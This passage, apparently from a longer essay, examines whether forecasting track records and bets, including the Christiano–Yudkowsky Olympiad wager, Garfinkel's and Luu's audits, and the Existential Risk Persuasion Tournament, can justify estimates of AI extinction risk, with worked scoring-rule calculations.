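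Quirk also searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed twelve examples. About half concern what superhuman AI will do or be able to do, so nobody can check them yet. One of the others was wrong. When flight attendant Vesna Vulović's plane crashed in 1972, it would have been an easy call that she would die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves offer her case as a ray of hope, to show that an easy call can be wrong. The examples can't give an error rate, because they were picked to illustrate an idea.

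The book says "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints" in a passage about how long AI will take to overtake people. The endpoint there is only that machines will one day be smarter than humans, which many people who expect no catastrophe also believe. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument to show that these machines would defeat humanity.

### The stronger player wins

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, uses chess to show that an outcome can be predictable when the path to it isn't. Someone playing Stockfish 17, a far stronger player, couldn't predict its moves, because that would take equal skill, but could easily predict that it would win. A footnote explains how this can be coherent when the moves determine the result. The rules of chess settle which positions are winning, but no human can work out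 all their consequences, so a surprising move by a stronger player suggests that the observer has missed something about the position.

The rejoinder is that this confidence rests on a record of earlier games. Chess ratings make that plain. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 800 points, that is about 0.01. The formula uses no information about moves, but the ratings come entirely from past results. A spectator who knew nothing about either player's earlier games would have much less reason to favour one of them, and humanity has never played a superintelligence.

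A defender can answer that the record need not involve the same two players. Yudkowsky and Soares point to what has usually happened when groups with very different technology met, such as the Aztecs facing guns. In a discussion under *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, someone gave the example of a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the twenty-first-century United States, whose outcome anyone could predict without a battle plan. The reply was that an AI able to make 500 years of progress before anyone noticed it was out of control would already have to be an "insanely strong superintelligence". The example is good evidence about who would win across such a gap, but not that the gap will open before anyone can react.

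Chess also settles questions that are open for AI. When a participant in the forum debate raised the Stockfish example, Barnett asked why creating an advanced AI should be a zero-sum game against it, and why all humans should be on one side and all AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning meant having more resources than people or killing everyone.

His question about what the AI would want is the most damaging to the analogy. Anyone who predicts a Stockfish win knows what Stockfish is trying to do, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict". Chess therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wants, and they still have to show that nearly anything it might want would be fatal to humans. The lottery is a better comparison for that claim, because if good outcomes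 are a tiny share of the possible ones, a blind draw will almost certainly miss them. But lottery players know how many combinations there are, and nobody has counted the preferences an AI could end up with. The draw also isn't blind, because developers try to shape those preferences in training, though they may do it badly. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and is less persuaded that it would choose to. He would stop its development whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%.

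### Flight, asteroids and nuclear war

The second premise, that a causal model constrains earlier events, is stronger. One participant in the forum debate distinguished between arbitrary predictions and predictions specific to the theory. An astronomer who expects an asteroid strike can predict the asteroid's path, though perhaps not its colour. People who predicted that Covid would infect millions within five months also had an estimate for the second month. In the participant's last example, nuclear war, the evidence comes from the effects of a single bomb rather than from an earlier stage of the war.

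Nobody can predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay, but even then, someone who is certain that it will decay within an hour can also give probabilities for the minutes before. If the half-life is one minute, the atom has a 50% chance of decaying in the first minute and a 75% chance of decaying within two. Observing a thousand such atoms would soon show whether those figures were wrong.

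Another participant offered early flight as a counterexample. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly long before anyone had a working machine, because birds could. Early designs had wings like a bird's, so the designers were right that people would fly but wrong about how. The participant thought superintelligence was similar, because human brains prove that intelligence is physically possible and it would be arbitrary to assume that humans have reached the maximum.

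Flight shows that someone can foresee an endpoint while being wrong about how people will reach it. But Leonardo could learn from birds only that flight was possible, and the Wright brothers flew about four centuries later. Barnett was willing to grant that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He did not accept that this supports a probability of doom above 80% this century without a global pause, and the example of flight doesn't support that estimate either.

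A third participant, who was worried about AI but less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, did make a prediction. This person thought that companies would probably build a fairly safe AI that could do many office jobs before any deadly AI existed, but doubted that being right would make anyone take the worry more seriously. That doubt was reasonable because, as with the dog in the burning room, plenty of people who expect no catastrophe predict the same thing.

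### Christiano's offer to bet on anything

In 2021 Paul Christiano tried to find out whether his model and Yudkowsky's differed on events before the AI catastrophe both men feared. They disagreed about *takeoff*, the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, in which AI visibly speeds up the economy for some years first. In a written conversation about Christiano's essay on the subject, Yudkowsky said his main expectation was that growth stays at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

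Christiano announced on the forum that he would bet with Yudkowsky on any topic related to AI, science or technology, and that Yudkowsky could pick. To get things started he suggested some areas himself:

- scores on AI benchmarks in one, two and five years
- practical tasks such as translation, warehouse robots and self-driving cars
- investment in AI research and the value of AI companies
- which technical approaches would succeed, and how large the improvements in published papers would be
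- progress outside AI, for example in solar power or fusion.

He expected to do better because he gave lower probabilities to sudden jumps. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved about as good as his own where they disagreed.

He argued for betting mainly because evidence is hard to judge in hindsight. He constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a paper with a surprisingly large effect or a company that had failed to invest in larger models, and he saw more that looked like evidence against it. But he couldn't be sure he was right about what Yudkowsky's view would have predicted, and forecasts made in advance would remove that doubt.

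Christiano also applied the point to Yudkowsky, who had mocked people for accepting the economist Robin Hanson's arguments in 2008 and then failing to foresee AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano argued that if such people really are surprised more often, the two views must predict different things. He said people should "mostly ignore the bluster" if Yudkowsky could name no subject except artificial general intelligence itself on which he expected to do better.

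Yudkowsky replied that events in the near future might not show whether he or Christiano was right. In his story, business continues as usual until the world starts to end sharply, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both would extrapolate straight-line trends for as long as those trends lasted. They also followed different subjects, and Yudkowsky had never tried to become an expert on how much money people invest in Intel. He proposed that Christiano write up "Paul's View of the Next Five Years". Ideally Yudkowsky would disagree with some of it, but even if he didn't, Christiano would get credit for whatever came true. Yudkowsky was also trying to write his own version, in which the world starts to end in 2025. He said only that his model did not rule this out, so its not happening counts very little against him.

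The counter-proposal would not have tested Christiano's claim, which was that he was more accurate than Yudkowsky across many modest disagreements. Checking that requires forecasts from both of them. Christiano replied that he had no bold secrets about the future. He added that if they did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterwards that the world had turned out as he said it would.

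Christiano also had an argument that they *must* disagree. Yudkowsky held that people can always find some measure that looks smooth in hindsight, but that they don't know beforehand which one it will be. Christiano reasoned that Yudkowsky should then give any measure named in advance a lower chance of staying smooth than a gradualist would, which makes every such measure a possible bet. This works for measures chosen without further information, but Yudkowsky had opinions about particular ones. He expected world economic output to stay on trend until the end, because deviations tend to get corrected, so on that measure he predicted smoothness and Christiano predicted a break.

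Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be "pretty surprised" if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely, but he gave no probability, and the two men were using different milestones for cars. Christiano had already asked for something more precise than "wouldn't be especially surprised". Yudkowsky thought they were still only drawing pictures of the future, which someone could use five years later to judge who had sounded right. Christiano admitted that betting might not be a good use of their time. He said he had tried to claim the high ground partly out of frustration, because he found Yudkowsky's comments on his essay condescending.

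Yudkowsky's reply shows a gap in the argument against him, but it also creates a problem for him. If the models agree about ordinary events, those events can't keep confirming his view, and his near-certainty has to rest on the claim that nearly all paths end in the same place. A doubter who puts the risk at 0.01% likewise has to claim that things will be fine whatever the details. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Quirk quotes them, ask readers who can't judge the whole argument to see at least that it's "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine", which is much easier to defend than the claim in their book's title.

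Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually named events that would distinguish their theories. Yudkowsky listed several that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including a world economy that doubles within some four-year period before the end, and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano said the second didn't describe his view, since he expected such spending only after humanity had dealt with the danger of misaligned AI. He was willing to bet on growth, though. According to the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. But he recognized that Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

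### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question that would settle sooner in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. The question came out of a discussion in November 2021, and Christiano later set down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold medal score under contest time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano invited him to name a higher figure so that the stakes would match his confidence. Christiano then treated Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16%. The stake was "epistemic credit", meaning how seriously people should take each of them afterwards.

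Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally number 6, but Yudkowsky gave no probability to compare. A bronze or silver medal would have earned neither of them credit, because Christiano thought those results much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

When Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* previewed the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, no AI had reached gold. That month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* records OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Both systems scored 35 out of 42. Willison (2025) noted that both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6.

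One possible objection was that OpenAI's system was an unreleased research model, while the public challenge that inspired the bet required developers to release their system openly before the contest. Yudkowsky had called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. A commenter under Christiano's post at first doubted that the result met the terms. A later comment reports that the prediction market on the question resolved as "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won at the last of the four contests.

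### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky gave gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the gold result favors Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit of evidence. If no AI had reached gold, the evidence would have favored Christiano by only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men expected that result.

Christiano originally wrote that anyone who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won their bet. A commenter thought 1.05 times as much was more sensible, because neither had put much work into the question. Christiano moved the sentence to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much. Someone in the thread pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right.

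The bit looks even smaller next to other people's forecasts. One commenter gave gold a 30% chance and, when asked why, cited only an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, this commenter beat Yudkowsky by log₂(0.30/0.16), or 0.9 bits. The prediction market stood at 58% at one point, until a trader bet it down to 40%, and a forecaster who had copied the lower figure would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits. If a better forecast about a mathematics contest gave someone authority on human extinction, the commenter would deserve nearly twice as much of it as Yudkowsky.

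The result does bear on takeoff, at least by Christiano's own account. He wrote beforehand that gold might raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and that of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first change implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. But he wrote that he would change these probabilities less if an AI reached gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. The 2025 result seems to be that weaker case.

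Christiano gave reasons to discount even this. He said the bet mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and investment had been low, so a surprise would show little about whether progress is smooth in areas with many well-funded competitors, which was the question he and Yudkowsky disagreed on about takeoff. The result is also harder to interpret because OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques, and a medal that came from improving general models fits the steady growth in AI investment that Christiano had predicted.

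The effect on a probability of doom is smaller still. If a reader gives catastrophe a 40% chance under hard takeoff and 20% under gradual takeoff, a 30% chance of hard takeoff makes the total 26%. Christiano's full update, to a 50% chance of hard takeoff, would raise the total to 30%, and the weaker update would raise it by less. For a reader choosing between Yudkowsky's view and the view that AI will become just as capable and remain friendly, the medal should change almost nothing, because it is about equally probable under both. Moving a reader from 20% to 99% would take a likelihood ratio of about 400, or between eight and nine bits. That would require nine wins like this one, on independent questions that each separated catastrophe from safety as sharply as the Olympiad separated two guesses about mathematics.

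## What a forecasting track record can show about extinction estimates

One bet on a mathematics contest yielded a single bit of evidence. A track record, meaning a forecaster's past predictions and their outcomes, can provide much more because evidence from separate questions adds up. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, written by the pseudonymous Jotto999 in May 2022, sets four conditions for such a record: advance registration, clear wording, stated probabilities and enough forecasts. The number of forecasts matters because if a thousand pundits each call ten coin flips, on average about one of them will get all ten right by luck, and people will remember that one.

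Jotto999 wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" several times to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo objected that the quotations didn't support this, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied". Kokotajlo added that neither he nor Yudkowsky had much of a record, and that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus over either of them.

Yudkowsky has given reasons for not building a forecasting track record. He thinks naming particular years is harmful, fears that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions", and worries about how short timelines affect people's mental health. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who never tests his intuitions can't know whether they are any good. He responded to the mental health concern by pointing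 out that Yudkowsky had spent years telling people they were doomed.

A longer reply, apparently from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, questioned whether the demand fits what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky had said only that Metaculus was wrong about when general AI would arrive, not that he could beat the site on a collection of loosely related questions. His own timeline was only that the median fell well before 2050, which is too broad to imply much about next year. Bensinger thought that a belief in fast takeoff implies just as little. It requires only that general AI will start working at some definite time, as inventions do, and that human intelligence is far from the maximum. Similarly, the first planes could carry more than any bird, and people could expect that without forecasting intermediate stages between birds and planes.

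Bensinger is right that broad beliefs don't entail narrow forecasts, but Jotto999 replied that nobody had asked for narrow ones, since a scoring rule can grade a broad forecast too. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the thirty years from 2025 to 2054, and another spreads his over the sixty years from 2025 to 2084. If the event comes in 2031, she gave that year 1/30 and he gave it 1/60, so she wins by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence. In the comments under the essay, a Metaculus forecaster named David Johnston reported having done something like this. His date for the AI question in dispute was 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved to 2026 after DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could handle language and play games. Yudkowsky could have recorded his own disagreement with Metaculus just as easily, though he would have gained only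 about one bit of evidence from it, and only once the question was settled.

### Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's predictions

A month after Jotto999's essay, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel looked at what Yudkowsky had predicted in the past. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is a warning against adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom merely because he holds it. Garfinkel put the risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of a per cent, which he called extremely high. He gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence:

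- In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon take over the world.
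- By the early 2010s he gave doom a probability of around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about future AI systems from the mathematics of rational choice. Garfinkel thought later critics had shown that these imply little or nothing about how such systems will behave.
- He had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this record into account.

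This list doesn't meet Jotto999's conditions for a track record either. Only the first two examples are dated predictions that have clearly failed, and neither came with a probability. The fourth and fifth count as failures only if Garfinkel's criticisms of the arguments are right. Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky is widely respected and often draws attention to his own successes. But a list of failures can't give an error rate, because someone who got 190 of 200 predictions right would still leave a critic ten failures to choose from.

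Anyone who checks old predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, because a correct one would have left nobody to check it. Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology therefore can't show that he is worse at predicting extinction than other people who have tried. It still counts against him, and it bears directly on his present view because it shows that he once expected near-term doom from a different technology.

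Garfinkel gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something. He later added a link to a clarification by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah about coherence arguments, and another to his own second thoughts on what the post had got right and wrong.

Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson shows how much room there is to argue about who was right when nobody wrote down probabilities. Yudkowsky claimed that later events had supported his side better. Garfinkel thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data fitted the following decade better, though he noted that Hanson had also praised CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts that turned out to be a dead end. Zack Davis, commenting under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, pointed out that Hanson had expected AI systems to use CYC well before they could use ordinary human writing, which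 language models showed to be wrong. Even so, Davis didn't count this as a forecasting record for Yudkowsky, because explaining afterwards why events were less surprising under one's own view is hardly more difficult than defending the view in the first place.

One part of the argument was later tested. Christiano said that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than in 2008, now that AI projects cost billions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3, and he expected teams of about ten to keep advancing the frontier. Ten months later, Davis counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Because Habryka had given a specific number, his forecast could be checked against this count, which he accepted as evidence against him.

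The sharpest criticism of Garfinkel came from a commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He thought readers should correct for that and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook more weight than almost anyone else's, because developing new ideas is unlike forecasting the weather and a mixed record is "the price of entry". Researchers who make few large claims leave no record to check. Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily have probabilities worth copying, and that it matters whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

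Ngo doubted that the difference between such estimates matters much in practice, since few decisions depend on a factor of two. Another commenter, apparently Shah, offered a counterexample: if doom from AI is 99.99% likely, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000, but if doom is less than 50% likely, it does so in more than half. A funder who adopted the 99.99% estimate would give almost nothing to pandemic work. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt that estimate without Yudkowsky's other opinions, including his view that money can do little about AI. That seems right, but it also means that a reader who wants to use Yudkowsky's 99% has to examine his reasons, and no track record can substitute for that.

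### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

AI sceptics have track records too. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu audited the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across, who mainly argues that AI has stopped improving and that the companies selling it are heading for collapse. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. In 2024 he had argued that AI systems could not get much better because their rate of made-up answers could fall no further. Luu found that nearly all of Zitron's predictions that had been settled were wrong, and that his reasons were usually wrong as well.

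Luu selected predictions more carefully than Garfinkel did. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for good or bad ones, read the posts it linked to, and threw out the cases where he thought it had misread them. This method still leaves the auditor a lot of discretion, because Luu also dropped predictions that he considered unfalsifiable or nearly certain to come true. One was that OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had scored this as a failure because OpenAI didn't collapse. Luu pointed out that the prediction came true because OpenAI raised the money, but he left it out because a company that loses money has to do one or the other.

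His reason holds up under the Brier score. A correct forecast at 99.9% adds a penalty of 0.000001, which barely changes the total but improves the average, so a forecaster could hide any number of misses by adding enough near-certain predictions. The score means little unless an auditor excludes such predictions, but an unfriendly auditor could judge each exclusion differently. Two auditors can end up far apart. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while Luu, in earlier work, checked the same predictions and arrived at 7%.

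Zitron also gave no probabilities. Luu read some of his phrasing as equivalent to 99.9999% or more. If that reading is fair, the logarithmic penalty for a single miss at 99.9999% is 13.8, about twenty times the penalty at 50%. If Zitron was exaggerating for effect, Luu's figure does not represent Zitron's actual confidence. Luu expected his own post to contain several errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had thought was about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

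Zitron and Yudkowsky have responded similarly to the demand for dates. Luu quotes Zitron as deciding that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", after which Zitron made fewer dated predictions and more open-ended ones. Yudkowsky avoids naming years because he thinks it spoils his judgment. Both may be sincere, but people can no longer score their predictions.

The audit of Zitron provides little evidence about extinction, because his failed predictions concern company finances and the pace of progress. But they matter to anyone whose low estimate of the risk depends on AI stalling. Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that AI is about to stall, and puts the risk at zero if it does and 5% if it doesn't. Her total estimate is 3%. If Zitron's failures lower her chance of a stall to 10%, the total rises to 4.5%. His mistakes don't weaken the position of Barnett and colleagues, who expect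 AI to transform the economy and remain correctable. Luu made a similar point, that the failures of people who hype AI don't make its critics any less wrong.

### Catching a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Suppose two forecasters met all of Jotto999's conditions, and the one with the better record gave extinction from AI a probability of 1% while the other gave it one in a million. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate, because a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

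They support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that he reports 1% for anything less likely than that. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

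A footnote gives the reasoning. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of questions where the true probability is below the floor, and even there the expected difference in score is tiny. Averaged over all questions, it is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck makes each forecaster's average vary by about √(0.1/*N*) after *N* questions. For the difference to stand out from the luck, *N* has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score. (These are orders of magnitude. With the constants kept in, the answers are about two billion and two trillion.)

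The size of these numbers depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that F and G answer different sets of questions. Most of the luck in a forecaster's score comes from the ordinary questions, where an event with a 50% chance happens or doesn't. If F and G answer different questions, each has separate luck, which outweighs the small difference between them. If they answer the same questions, they give the same answers to 99% of them and get the same scores on those, so that luck cancels out.

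The calculation for shared questions is not in their essay, but it is short. On a question with a true probability *p* below ε, F gains about ε − *p* on G under the logarithmic score if the event doesn't happen, and loses ln(ε/*p*) if it does. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

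*N* ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000.

Under the Brier score, the advantage has mean ε³/3 and variance ε⁴/3, so *N* ≈ 8.1/ε², or about 81,000. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, every question is informative, and both numbers shrink by a factor of a hundred.

| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
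| The same set | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same set, all events below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The last two rows are slightly too low because they assume luck follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate when only about five of the rare events would happen. Without that approximation, 108,000 becomes roughly 140,000. Real forecasters' mistakes on ordinary questions would also add noise to the middle row. A tournament with only rare-event questions would avoid most of this noise.

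A thousand questions is still a lot, but G's error in this example is mild, since most of the events he rates at 1% have true probabilities between 0.25% and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about far larger exaggeration, which is easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. The probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, by the first forecaster's estimates and 99.97% by the second's. If none happens, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1 against the first forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling the systematic overestimation of rare risks "empirically undetectable". A few hundred well-chosen questions would be enough to detect an overestimate that large.

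They also suggest that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken forecast of 0%, so they think an unsure forecaster will rationally report the high end of her range. But her best report under that rule is the average of the risks she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, as one of their own footnotes implies. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, she should report 0.505%. That is about half the high figure and about fifty times the low one, so the upward push exists but is weaker than they suggest.

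Their other objection is harder to answer by calculation. Suppose a forecaster who has called many elections correctly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her election record is no reason to take this prediction seriously, because the two subjects have too little in common. Similarly, a thousand questions about rare floods, bank failures and reactor accidents could show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but not that she knows anything about how machines far more capable than people would behave.

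Jotto999 answered a similar worry, that performance on three-year questions is no evidence of performance on thirty-year ones. Perhaps people who are well calibrated on three-year AI questions do no better than chance at thirty years, and neither does anyone else. But if anyone does do better, they are more likely to come from the calibrated group. This modest claim is plausible, and it suggests a test, which is to find people with proven short-range skill and see how likely they think extinction is.

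### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to that test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had been highly accurate on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The other half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good estimates.

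Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. The merged groups argued again before everyone submitted new individual forecasts. The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they wanted people to write rationales that would improve other people's forecasts.

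The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, so the best way to predict careful colleagues is to think carefully oneself. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI extinction, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. They also point out that participants in any later tournament could copy this one's median forecasts.

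The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were far apart.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert put the risk about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. Among experts, the upper-quartile estimate was 48 times the lower-quartile one, so a reader who trusted the experts would still have to decide which ones to believe.

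Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate moved neither side materially, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They would find this puzzling if participants had been patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when there is no prospect of embarrassment. In support of the second explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. These participants also overestimated how high others' long-range AI forecasts would be.

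The first of those findings has another possible explanation. Someone whose theory of AI agrees with everyone else's until late in AI's development would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, and Yudkowsky had described his own view in roughly those terms. The second finding is harder to explain that way, because a theory about AI is no reason to misjudge what other participants in the tournament think, and reciprocal scoring penalized that misjudgment. Still, the superforecasters were no more likely than the specialists to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100, so the explanation that Karger and colleagues offer for stubbornness could apply to the superforecasters as well.

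Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' rationales and found that few were based on quantitative models. Some participants imagined an AI that talks its operators into handing over critical systems, or one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Others thought AI would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Such stories can describe a possibility, but it is hard to see how anyone would use them to choose 3% over 0.38%.

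### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, so the organisers could check whether forecasters who had been right about the near future tended to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks, including the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal that also decided the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

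| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four likelihood ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. A reader who initially trusted both groups equally and applied that ratio directly to their extinction forecasts would have raised her estimate from 1.7% to almost 3%.

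Multiplying the ratios counts one surprise four times, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' median was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both the climate and the AI questions. That general tendency could explain why they did better on AI, where progress was fast, without any special insight into the field.

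Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median forecast still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

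The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of the "no change" rule partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Applied to extinction, the same rule gives a probability of zero every year, and its record will be perfect until extinction occurs. A forecaster could achieve high short-range accuracy on questions like these largely by expecting things to stay as they are, and would bring that habit to the question about 2100.

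The comparison most relevant to Jotto999's argument was between individuals. The institute sorted participants by short-range accuracy and looked at their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

The result leaves open whether forecasting skill helps at long range, because nobody knows the true risk and so nobody can tell whether the accurate forecasters are closer to it. The test also had limited power. If all 169 participants entered the comparison, it would have missed a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy. For now, though, this record gives no grounds for choosing between 3% and 0.38%. The superforecasters' judgment on these questions was no better than the experts',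 so a sceptic can't cite their figure as the verdict of people with better judgment. The experts did forecast AI benchmarks better, but someone who is alarmed can't use that to dismiss the superforecasters, because more accurate individuals didn't tend to give higher estimates of the risk.

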